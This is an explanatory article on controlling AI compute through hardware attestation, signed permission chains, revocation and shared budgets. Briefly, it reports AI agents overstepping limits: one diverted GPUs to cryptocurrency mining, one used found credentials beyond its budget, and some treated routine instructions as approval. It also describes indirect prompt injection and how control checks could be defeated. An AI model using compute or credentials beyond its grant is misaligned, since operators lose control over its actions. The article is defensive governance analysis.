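# Enforcing authority over AI compute in hardware, and how it connects to software permission chains

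## What does it mean to enforce authority over AI compute?

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. At large scale, it comes mostly from AI accelerators, which are chips suited to the arithmetic AI requires, such as data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Enforcing authority over compute means making those chips do only the work that someone with the right to decide has permitted. Software permission systems determine which person or program may start a job on which machines, and they let the holder of a permission pass part of it on to others. Hardware mechanisms, many still at the research stage, would build a check into the chip itself, so that it could prove what it is running or stop working without a valid permit.

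*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the three reasons that policy writers usually give for controlling chips rather than data or algorithms. Compute is detectable because big training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is quantifiable because the number of operations gives a rough measure of what a training run can produce. It is excludable because a seller can decline to sell a chip, though it is much harder to control how a buyer uses the chip after the sale.

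### Authority and power

Authority is permission to act, and power is the ability to act. Bucci and Lu make this distinction for automated systems in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from an industry group that writes standards for digital identity. Among people, rules and professional norms keep the two separate. For example, a bank clerk can reach the cash drawer but usually leaves it alone. Software needs explicit checks to get the same result. Without them, Bucci and Lu write, capability and authority "collapse", and a system's actions are limited only by what it is able to do.

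AI agents have already used compute in ways their operators did not intend. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an AI agent in training at Alibaba diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining that nobody had asked for. In *RSIGym* (2026), an agent with a fixed budget used credentials it found to call AI models outside that budget.

Laws have the same gap. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case of smuggling under the US export controls of the time. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The export controls were in force throughout, but nothing checked compliance where the chips were used, and the chips would have worked equally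 well in either country.

A permission is binding only where something checks it and can refuse the action. Bucci and Lu divide this work into three jobs. Policy sets out who may do what, an authorisation decision tests one action against the policy, and enforcement stops the action if the test fails. People often write a policy and assume that enforcement will follow, which Bucci and Lu call a common source of governance failure. They also want refusal to be the default, so that if a network outage prevents the check, the action does not go ahead. Refusing does little harm when the action is opening a file. For a training run, it could mean that a broken network link leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, so anyone who applies this default to compute has to decide how long work may continue on an earlier authorisation.

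The classic account of what a good check requires is half a century old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed what he called a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor looks up whether the user behind that program has permission. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

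- nobody can tamper with it
- it runs on every access, without exception
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely

He then applied them to a real machine, a Honeywell 635 running the operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but whenever a program needed input or output, the operating system took over in a mode that suspended the confinement, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself counted as the check, then the check was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, and nobody could test it completely.

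The requirements apply to AI chips with little change. A licence check fails the first requirement if the chip's owner can edit it out. It fails the second if it covers jobs that go through the official queue but not those an engineer starts by logging in to the machine directly. It fails the third if it is scattered through a huge body of driver software.

### Keys, signatures and the root of trust

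A checker has to confirm that a permission is genuine, usually by testing a digital signature. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software combines the private key with a message to produce a short string, the signature, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message. Suppose a regulator signs the sentence "Operator A may run 10,000 chips until Sunday". If Operator A changes 10,000 to 20,000, the test fails, and without the private key Operator A cannot produce a new signature that passes. A valid signature proves only that the holder of the private key signed this exact text. It doesn't show whether the signer had the right to grant the permission or has since withdrawn it.

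A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. When someone opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, and the browser checks it against its built-in public keys of certificate authorities. Chip makers can similarly put a unique private key into each chip and sign a certificate for the matching public key, so a remote party can tell a real chip from a program that imitates one. Attestation builds on this by having the chip sign a statement about the software it has loaded.

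All of this fails if someone copies the private key. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the common defence, which is to store keys and sign with them inside a separate device. Many servers contain a small version of this device, the trusted platform module, which decrypts its private keys only inside itself.

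Whoever holds the key that signs compute licences can have more control over compute than the people formally in charge. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people an AI agent affects should periodically decide whether it may keep operating, by contributing for or against it. Their decision would be issued as a signed compute licence with a budget and an expiry date, so the same licence would both record the decision and enforce it. However, anyone who obtained the signing key could issue a licence that the group had refused.

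An attacker might also replace the software that checks the signature. The most valuable target is firmware, the low-level software that controls a particular piece of hardware and starts before the operating system. Bartock and colleagues give the example of LoJax, malware that researchers discovered in 2018. It sat in the firmware of infected computers, survived a complete reinstallation of the operating system, and evaded ordinary virus scans.

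Secure boot defends against this kind of attack. When the machine starts, the first piece of code checks the signature on the firmware before running it. The firmware then checks the boot loader (the program that starts the operating system), and the boot loader checks the operating system. A piece that fails its check does not run. Apple's phones and laptops do this with a security module called the Secure Enclave, which CNAS notes ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems can run. A related technique records the software that loads instead of blocking it. Each stage computes a hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes, and stores it for later inspection.

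Each link in this chain relies on the one before it, except the first, which is called the root of trust. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary, reproduces a blunter definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 11889: a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. "Trusted" here means that the other links depend on the component, not that anyone has shown it to be trustworthy.

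Designers face a trade-off over where to put the root. Bartock and colleagues point out that a root in unchangeable hardware is difficult to subvert but may be impossible to repair, whereas a root in firmware can be updated, including by attackers. They advise keeping the root as small as possible, which is also Anderson's third requirement.

### The layers of a data centre

When a researcher asks an AI agent to run an experiment, the agent (a program in which an AI model chooses the actions) sends a request using a cloud account's credentials. The cloud provider's systems check the request against the account's limits. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, finds free accelerators. The operating system on those machines launches the job, firmware manages the accelerators, and the chips do the arithmetic. Different parties normally control these layers.

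| Layer | What it does | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Chooses and requests actions | The user or team that deploys it; the model's developer shapes its behaviour |
| Cloud account | Ties requests to an identity, a quota and a bill | The cloud operator runs the system; the customer's administrators assign rights within the account |
| Scheduler | Assigns jobs to chips | The cloud operator, or a customer who rents a whole cluster |
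| Operating system | Launches programs and keeps them apart | The cloud operator, or a customer who rents the bare machine |
| Firmware | Starts and manages the accelerator | The chip maker writes and signs it; the operator installs it |
| Chip | Performs the calculations | The chip maker designs it; the owner has it in hand |

One company often has several of these roles. A laboratory that owns its data centre is customer, operator and owner at once, so a check that relies on the customer and operator having different interests does little in that case.

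The main argument for putting checks into hardware is that whoever controls a lower layer can usually defeat the checks above it. Someone who controls the operating system can alter the scheduler's files, and someone who controls the firmware can often mislead the operating system. Bartock and colleagues observe that attackers have been moving to lower layers for this reason, as high-level software has become better defended.

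One weakness of this argument is that the facts that give a permission its meaning are near the top. The account system records which team a user belongs to and what that team may spend, but the data and instructions that reach the chip need not show whose job they belong to or who approved it. Cloud providers already log each customer's chip-hours, accelerator type, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, so they miss chips on a company's own premises and work split among several providers.

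### Who might try to get round the check

Before 1972, computer security was mostly about keeping strangers out. Anderson argued that the harder problem was a malicious user with a legitimate account, who writes programs to subvert the machine from inside. AI compute has a wider range of possible adversaries, because the adversary may own the machine. The list below orders them roughly from weakest to strongest.

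1. An outside intruder has no account and no access to the building, and must steal credentials or find a flaw in software that faces the internet.
2. A tenant, meaning a customer who rents chips, has a valid account and can run programs of its own choosing. It may want more compute than it has paid for, or another tenant's data.
3. An AI agent holds only some of its tenant's rights, so on paper it is the weaker of the two. It ranks higher here because it can try far more approaches in an hour than a person can, and because it may come across credentials that its user forgot to remove. Its user may be entirely honest and unaware of what it is doing.
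4. The cloud operator runs the account system, the scheduler and usually the operating system, and its staff can walk up to the racks. It can also change the records that everyone else relies on.
5. The chip's owner can take the chip out of the server, attach instruments to it, and spend months on the problem. Operator and owner are frequently the same company, but an operator that leases its chips has to give them back in working order.
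6. A state can do what an owner can do, with specialised laboratories. It can also compel companies on its territory to hand over keys, or arrange for a hidden flaw to enter a chip during design or manufacture.

The middle of this order is debatable, since a very capable agent might be more dangerous than a careless operator. But there is a real break between the third and fourth places, because from the fourth onwards the adversary has physical access to the hardware. Calling a chip "secure" therefore means little without naming the adversary. Ansari, who sorts adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states, notes that high-end accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 already have signed firmware and secure boot in some form. Their designers built these features for shared clouds, where the danger is one customer attacking another, and the features do not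 protect the chip against physical attack. CNAS makes the same point about commercial hardware mechanisms in general.

### A permission that passes through five hands

Suppose a licensing body authorises an operator to run 10,000 AI chips for seven days, or 10,000 × 24 × 7 = 1,680,000 chip-hours. The operator grants part of this to a laboratory, which grants part of its share to one of its teams. The team grants a portion to an AI agent that runs experiments, and the agent grants a smaller portion to a sub-agent it has started for a single task. This series of grants is a permission chain. Each party in it is a principal, meaning a person, organisation or program that can hold authority and act on it.

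Even the first grant contains more than one limit. Twenty thousand chips running for three and a half days would use the same 1,680,000 chip-hours, so if the licensing body wants to limit the size of a training run, it has to cap the number of chips as well as total chip-hours. Each later grant should be narrower than the one it came from, but that doesn't ensure that the grants together stay within the licence. The operator could promise 1,000,000 chip-hours to each of two laboratories. Either promise fits within the licence, but together they exceed it, and detecting the excess requires a running count across both.

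Limits are easier to enforce at some points in the chain than at others. The operator's scheduler can refuse a sub-agent that asks for more than its portion, provided that the agent's limits have reached the scheduler in a form it can check. The same applies to the team and the laboratory. The licensing body cannot rely on the scheduler, because an operator that breaks its terms by running 11,000 chips also controls the accounts, the scheduler and the operating systems. To stop the operator, the licensing body needs inspectors on site or a check that the operator cannot alter, and the chip is the obvious place for such a check. But a check in the chip that counts hours for the licensing body does not stop the sub-agent from using the team's remaining share, unless someone builds a way to carry the lower grants down to the hardware.

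## How does a software permission chain pass authority down and take it back?

Authority under a licence for 10,000 chips passes through an operator, a laboratory, a team and an agent before it reaches a sub-agent with a single job. Each of these four needs a way to pass on only part of its authority. Many computer systems make this difficult because they decide each request by looking up who sent it.

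### Access lists and capabilities

An access list belongs to a resource, such as a file or a group of chips, and names the people and programs that may use it. When a request arrives, the system identifies the sender and checks whether they are on the list. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, describes how sharing goes wrong with access lists. Alice puts Bob on the list for her file. Bob wants Carol to read the file too, but only Alice can change the list, so if Alice is away, Bob either waits or gives Carol his password. If he gives her the password, Carol can do everything Bob can do, and all her actions are logged as Bob's.

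A capability is an unforgeable object that identifies a resource and what the holder may do with it. The holder presents it like a train ticket, and the system checks the object instead of looking up the holder. *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of these systems, traces the word to Dennis and Van Horn of MIT, who in 1966 described a supervisor program for computers that ran several people's programs at once. In their design, each computation had a list of capabilities, and each entry pointed to one object and specified what the computation could do with it.

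Most programs instead run with ambient authority, which means they can use every permission of the account they run under without specifying which one an action relies on. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates the danger with a "nearly true" story set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) and name a file for its debugging output. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describes the attack. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, which customers could not access. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found that it could, and let the output overwrite the billing records.

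Every check worked correctly. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and nothing in the request showed which it was using. If customers had needed to supply a capability for the output file, the attack would have failed, because no customer had a capability for the billing file.

AI agents are easier to confuse than compilers because text can redirect them. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AGENTCAP* that this attack doesn't have to get past any authorisation check, since the agent already has permission to do what the attacker wants. An agent that holds all of its team's cloud credentials could start a job for a stranger, much as the compiler overwrote the billing file. Agents may also misuse their authority without an attacker. OpenAI reported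 in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission for things nobody had approved.

### What makes a chain valid

Across a network, a capability is a token, a short signed message. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) defines one for US government systems in which agents hand work to each other. Each token contains an identifier, the grantor, the recipient, the permitted actions, the purpose of the task, the policies that apply, a hash of the previous token, an expiry time and a signature. A token for compute also needs a budget. Suresh and Gao's AgentCap includes a budget that counts calls to a tool, and the number of further times the recipient may delegate.

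The designs differ in detail, but a valid chain generally meets these conditions:

- The recipient of each grant is the grantor of the next one, so the chain has no gaps.
- Each token contains the hash of the token before it. If someone edits an earlier token, its hash changes and the link breaks.
- No grant is wider than the grant it came from.
- The number of further delegations allowed falls at every step.
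- No token outlasts its parent.

Suresh and Gao write the last three as inequalities. If a parent token permits action *a* on resource *r*, with budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining depth *d*, then a child token must satisfy *a′ = a*, *r′ = r*, *b′ ≤ b*, *e′ ≤ e* and *d′ < d*. The chain must eventually end because *d* is a whole number that falls with each new token. Suresh and Gao keep the action fixed, while Patil lets a grantor drop some of the permitted actions. Patil also requires every policy attached to the first grant to stay attached, so restrictions can be added along the chain but not removed.

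Applied to the seven-day licence, with invented numbers for the lower grants, a valid chain could look like this:

| Grant | Chip-hours | Expires at end of | Further delegations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing body to operator | 1,680,000 | Day 7 | 4 |
| Operator to laboratory | 400,000 | Day 7 | 3 |
| Laboratory to team | 50,000 | Day 5 | 2 |
| Team to agent | 2,000 | Day 3 | 1 |
| Agent to sub-agent | 100 | Day 2 | 0 |

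The depth limit is the most disputed of these conditions. Bucci and colleagues argue that bans on further delegation make systems less secure, because people and agents get round them by sharing credentials or forwarding requests for someone else. If the agent above could not delegate, it might give the sub-agent its own token, which would expose 2,000 chip-hours instead of 100 and hide which agent had used them. This is a good argument against tight limits, but a weaker one against a generous limit meant to stop agents from creating sub-agents without end.

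A valid chain can still pass down broader permission than the user gave. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy is correct, but the system that issues the credential turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service then validates the credential correctly and could deliver anything to anyone. A grant of "100 chip-hours for this experiment" could likewise become "may submit jobs" if the scheduler's credentials cannot record the limit.

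### Checking a chain from the last grant to the first

When the sub-agent asks for chips, it presents its token together with the tokens above it. In AgentCap, the program that checks them (the verifier) starts with the last token. It tests the grantor's signature, compares the token's limits with the parent's limits recorded at delegation, and checks whether anyone has revoked the token. It then moves up to the next token and repeats these checks. In the example, it would confirm that the agent signed the last grant, that 100 chip-hours is no more than 2,000, that day 2 is no later than day 3, and that 0 is less than 1. If the sub-agent's token claimed 3,000 chip-hours, the check would fail at this step, even if every grant above it were valid.

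At the top, the verifier checks the first token against a public key it already holds. In AgentCap this key belongs to the policy engine, the program that decides which requests to allow. In the compute example it would belong to the licensing body. Every step has to pass at the time of the request, and AgentCap never reuses the result of an earlier check.

Once the verifier has established that the permission is genuine, AgentCap's gateway, which stands between the agent and its tools, checks that the agent presenting the token is the one the token names, that the request matches the permitted action and resource, and that some budget remains. Suresh and Gao found that all this takes a median of 151.4 microseconds for a three-level chain, which is negligible for a job that will occupy chips for hours.

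AgentCap was tested on two public collections of prompt-injection attacks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in settings such as banking and travel, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The table compares each model with and without AgentCap.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% without, 5.1% with | 73.6% without, 74.9% with |
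| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% without, 0% with | 75.7% without, 75.0% with |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% without, 8.6% with | 74.1% without, 62.2% with |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% without, 0% with | 73.0% without, 65.4% with |

These are large reductions, but each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. When no attack was under way, AgentCap lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points because it sometimes refused legitimate calls. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls cannot catch. Others exploited details the policy did not cover.

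These results are weaker evidence about permission chains than they may seem, because the attacks mostly test whether a gate in front of the tools can stop a misled agent. AgentCap's gate also does several things besides checking tokens, such as refusing a payment if the recipient's name came only from an untrusted document. The evidence on delegation itself comes from a smaller set of scenarios that Suresh and Gao wrote, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

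Patil reports that SentinelAgent blocked all 150 attacks in a set of 516 scenarios and none of the 366 legitimate requests. But Patil also wrote the scenarios, and designed each kind of attack so that at least one of the system's checks could catch it. The results for the different kinds of check are more useful. Patil ran a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, over about 2.7 million states and found no case in which a grant became wider than its parent. This supports the design, though the real code could still contain mistakes. SentinelAgent also uses a language model to judge whether each subtask fits the user's original purpose, and that check caught only 13% of attacks when the attacker paraphrased carefully. Software can reliably compare numbers such as 100 and 2,000, but comparing an agent's task with what its user meant is much harder, and a longer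 chain gives the meaning more chances to drift.

### Narrowing a token online or offline

In one approach, a server issues the narrower token at each step. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many screens that ask whether an app may access your account, has an extension for this called token exchange. The agent sends its token to an authorisation server and requests a narrower one for the sub-agent. The server checks its policy and issues the new token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends tokens that name both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it, so that anyone reading the log can tell them apart. Token exchange keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, but each delegation has to wait for the server.

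Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth fits agents poorly. They object that a chain of agents needs several nested tokens, and that each token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, while agents come up with actions nobody listed in advance. The second objection matters less for compute, because a limit of, say, 100 chip-hours covers any experiment an agent might run, whether or not anyone anticipated it.

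In the other approach, the holder narrows the token without contacting anyone. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, do this with a keyed hash H, which combines a secret key with a message to produce a short string. The issuing service uses its secret key *k* to compute *s₀* = H(*k*, identifier) and gives the holder the identifier and *s₀*. To add a restriction such as "at most 100 chip-hours", the holder computes *s₁* = H(*s₀*, restriction) and passes on the identifier, the restriction and *s₁*, but not *s₀*. The service can verify the token by repeating the calculation from *k*. The recipient can add more restrictions in the same way but cannot remove one, because they cannot work backwards from *s₁* to *s₀*.

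Verifying a Macaroon requires the secret key *k*, which also lets the verifier create new tokens. Biscuit, a later format, avoids this by using public-key signatures. Each block of the token contains a public key, and the matching private key signs the next block, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole token without being able to forge one. An operator's scheduler could therefore verify a licensing body's grant without holding any of that body's secrets, which suits licences that pass between organisations.

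### Taking authority back

The simplest way to end a grant is to let it expire. Suppose an agent is using 1,000 chips and its team withdraws permission just after issuing a 24-hour token. If nothing checks for revocation, the agent can use up to 24,000 more chip-hours. With a five-minute token, it can use at most about 83. Any tokens derived from it expire by then too, because no token outlasts its parent. However, a five-minute token must be renewed 288 times a day, and any outage of the issuing server longer than five minutes also halts legitimate work.

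The alternative is to check each token against a list of revoked ones. Revocation can then take effect almost at once, and revoking a grant also disables the grants below it if the verifier checks every token in the chain, as AgentCap does. Revoking the team's grant then disables the agent and the sub-agent, even if the team never knew that the sub-agent existed. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of protocols with the same rule for agents from different organisations, but it presents only a design and leaves performance tests to later papers.

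Revocation is difficult because every verifier has to learn of it. South calls it largely unsolved for tokens whose permissions people narrow offline, because the issuer may not know where the copies are or which services accept them. South also suggests limiting how many times a holder can use a token, to reduce the damage if revocation comes late. Combining expiry with a revocation lookup works better than either alone. Bucci and colleagues note that a service has to remember a revoked token only until it would have expired, which keeps the revocation list short. Patil varies the method with the risk, so a dangerous action waits for a fresh check, a moderately risky one relies on a check repeated at intervals, and a harmless one goes ahead and leaves a record.

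A theft in August 2025 shows how much a delay in revoking access matters. Attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's sales chat product, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of organisations. Google's Threat Intelligence Group dated the copying from 8 August to at least 18 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce's systems accepted them from whoever presented them. Revocation ended that access but could not recover the copied data. According to Google, the attackers searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys, which revoking Drift's tokens did not disable.

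One defence is to tie each token to a private key, so that a thief needs the key as well. This helps only if the key is better protected than the token. Bucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents can keep secrets, since a clever enough prompt might extract them. Zou and colleagues therefore keep the key in a separate protected program, which they call the kernel. The agent can request a signature from the kernel but has no access to the key.

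Revocation may also be necessary when nobody has stolen a token. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a chain in which an attacker takes over an agent near the top after it has delegated work. The agents below still have valid tokens, and their own behaviour may look normal. Khan and Syed separate the authority an agent received from the part it may use now, so a security alert anywhere in the chain can reduce what the agent may use without changing what it received. They work through examples but don't test a running system, and their design relies on something else to raise the alert.

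For compute, permission is hardest to revoke when a job is already running. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. A training run may need permission only once, at the start, and then occupy thousands of chips for weeks. For revocation to affect such a run, the scheduler has to recheck permission while the job runs and be able to stop it, preferably after saving the work so far.

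### Two valid tokens can spend the same budget

Attenuation, the rule that no grant may be wider than its parent, does not limit the total granted, as the operator that promised 1,000,000 chip-hours to each of two laboratories showed. The excess multiplies further down the chain. Suppose the operator and every laboratory, team and agent made two grants, each as large as the one it held. Every grant would satisfy *b′ ≤ b*, but 16 sub-agents would each have a valid token for the full 1,680,000 chip-hours, or 26,880,000 in total.

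Permission to read a file does not have this problem, because reading a file doesn't use it up. The tokens that Patil defines list permitted actions and have no budget, so narrowing is enough for them. Compute does get used up, so it also needs a conservation rule, under which the total hours used by everyone below a grant never exceed that grant.

One remedy is to subtract each grant from the holder's budget, so a team that grants 30,000 of its 50,000 chip-hours has 20,000 left. Someone has to track the balance, because a holder who narrows tokens offline can create two for the same hours, and neither recipient can tell. Subtraction also wastes compute when one agent finishes with hours left over while another has run out.

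Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record instead. In their example, a user wants to buy one item, and the user's agent delegates to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, an agent must reserve the item before buying it, and the system must check what is left and make the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two agents sharing a remaining 100 chip-hours could each see 100 available, reserve 60, and together use 120.

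A compute job would work in a similar way. Before starting a job that needs 10 chips for up to 10 hours, the scheduler reserves 100 chip-hours from the sub-agent's budget and from every budget above it, and refuses the job if any of them is too small. If the job finishes after six hours, the scheduler returns the unused 40. Zhou and Zhang point out that when a request times out, the requester may not know whether it succeeded, so a retry needs the same identifier as the first attempt, and the reservation has to stay in place until someone finds out what happened. This problem is worse with agents than with ordinary software, because an agent may change its plan after a timeout and send a different request for the same work.

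A shared counter gives up much of the advantage of offline tokens, because the scheduler must now reach the counter before it starts a job. The operator can partly fix this by dividing the budget in advance. With two data centres, for example, it could give each a counter with half of the hours. Both could then keep starting jobs during a network failure without exceeding the total, although one might run out while the other still had hours left.

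### What every chain assumes

All of these checks depend on conditions that the chain cannot verify. Suresh and Gao assume that the policy engine, the gateway and the signing keys are sound, and that an agent can reach tools only through the gateway. Zou and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the root key of their central registry, and that the kernel enforces the limits and never signs without authorisation. In SentinelAgent, a central service signs every grant, and Patil states that if an attacker takes over that service, "all guarantees are void".

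Someone who steals the root key can sign a new first grant of any size, and every later check will pass. Patil simulated a version with three signing servers in which any two had to agree, and it kept working safely when one produced corrupt signatures. This makes theft harder, but someone who controls two of the servers can still sign any first grant.

The other assumption is that the machine doing the checking applies the rules correctly. This is reasonable when an operator wants to control its own customers and their agents, but not when the licensing body wants to control the operator, which runs the verifier, the counter and the scheduler. The operator could change the verifier to approve everything, and the signature on the first grant would still be genuine. To rely on the operator's checks, the licensing body would need proof of what software the checking machine is running, and that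 proof would have to come from hardware the operator cannot alter.

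## What can a secure enclave prove about how a chip is being used?

A licensing body that relies on an operator's scheduler needs to know that the operator has not altered it. The body can check this remotely if the scheduler runs in a secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps code and data out of reach of the rest of the machine, including its operating system and the staff who run the machine. Attestation lets a remote party check what the enclave has loaded before relying on it.

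Cloud companies sell the combination as confidential computing, mostly to customers who want to process medical records, trade secrets or valuable model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) on other people's computers. Encryption has long protected data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. CPU makers were the first to protect data during processing. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX support confidential virtual machines, which are software-defined computers whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key the host's operator cannot read. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

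The GPU cannot provide this protection alone. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs Nvidia's largely undocumented design by intercepting messages between its parts. The paper points out that the confidential virtual machine holds the data before it goes to the GPU and controls the GPU's setup, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

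### Who checks whom

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the parties to an attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's main technical standards, published it. The table applies these names to an operator that has a licence for 10,000 Nvidia chips.

| Role | What it does | In the example |
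|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The operator's server, with its CPU and GPUs |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | Nvidia for the GPU; AMD or Intel for the CPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | Nvidia for GPU firmware and drivers; the scheduler's developer for the scheduler |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values and signs a result | Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, or a verifier that someone else runs |
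| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The licensing body |

If the licensing body uses Nvidia's service, Nvidia fills three of the five roles, so choosing who runs the verifier is partly a choice about the root of trust.

The result can reach the licensing body in different ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In their background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the licensing body, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. A passport-style result resembles a capability token in that both are signed messages the holder presents, but the result describes a machine, while the token grants a permission. A scheduler needs both to control who uses the chips and what runs on them.

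### From a fused key to a signed report

On an Nvidia GPU, attestation works roughly as follows. Most of the detail comes from Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses on the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read this device identity key. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, secure boot checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
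3. The GPU computes hashes of its firmware and settings, which engineers call measurements. It mixes some of them with its fused secret to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for it.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
5. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key.
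6. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the copy in the GPU's driver. It then checks the signature on the report.
7. The verifier downloads signed reference files for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares the measurements with the values they allow. If any measurement fails to match, the GPU fails the check.

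The nonce prevents an operator from reusing an old report. Without it, the operator could run approved software on Monday, save the report, install something else on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report. With a new nonce each time, the verifier knows that the GPU signed the report after receiving the request. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than the signature. A report signed on Tuesday can contain hashes from when the machine started on Monday, so it doesn't rule out later changes to the running software by an intruder. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but many enclaves have no clock of their own and cannot trust an outside one. The same problem affects any permission whose expiry date the enclave must enforce.

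The GPU's report covers its own firmware and configuration, but does not identify the program sending it work. That program runs on the CPU, so the verifier needs a second report to identify it. *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild* (Christer and Rezabek) explains that AMD's SEV-SNP hashes the contents of a virtual machine's memory at launch. Intel's TDX does this too, and also has registers for measuring code and data that load later. These later measurements can include the operator's scheduler. Intel describes attesting the CPU and GPU together as more secure than attesting the GPU alone.

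At the end, the relying party gets a list of findings. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes the hardware model, a device identifier, the nonce, whether secure boot was on, and whether the driver and firmware versions match their reference files.

A failed attestation check does not prove that anyone tampered with the chip. Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel so that the rest of the chip keeps working. Nvidia warned that this repair changed the measurements and made healthy GPUs fail attestation under older drivers. A regulator that treated every mismatch as a violation would have wrongly accused some operators whose GPUs had only been repaired.

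A chip can pass the check and still be vulnerable, because the reference values match the official firmware even if that firmware has a flaw. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the GPU and its driver encrypted the content of the commands they exchanged but left most of the metadata readable. An attacker who controlled the host could see when commands ran, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. An H100 with this weakness would still pass, since it would be running the software that Nvidia published.

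### From one chip to a whole rack

Large AI models run on many GPUs at once, so proof about a single GPU is of limited use. As late as early 2026, descriptions of GPU enclaves often treated them as confined to one chip, which was accurate for some systems. The server that Gu and colleagues used had eight H100s, but its confidential mode did not support using them together. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes for the newer B200 offered general support for only one GPU per confidential virtual machine.

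Nvidia's support has since grown. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the Hopper and Blackwell modes in the table, and Nvidia's product page gives the size of the newer Vera Rubin rack.

| System | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 GPU | None |
| Hopper, eight-GPU mode | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
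| Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

According to Nvidia, attestation in Hopper's eight-GPU mode also covers the four switches that connect the GPUs. Leaving the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted makes the system faster, but someone who could tap those links might read the data.

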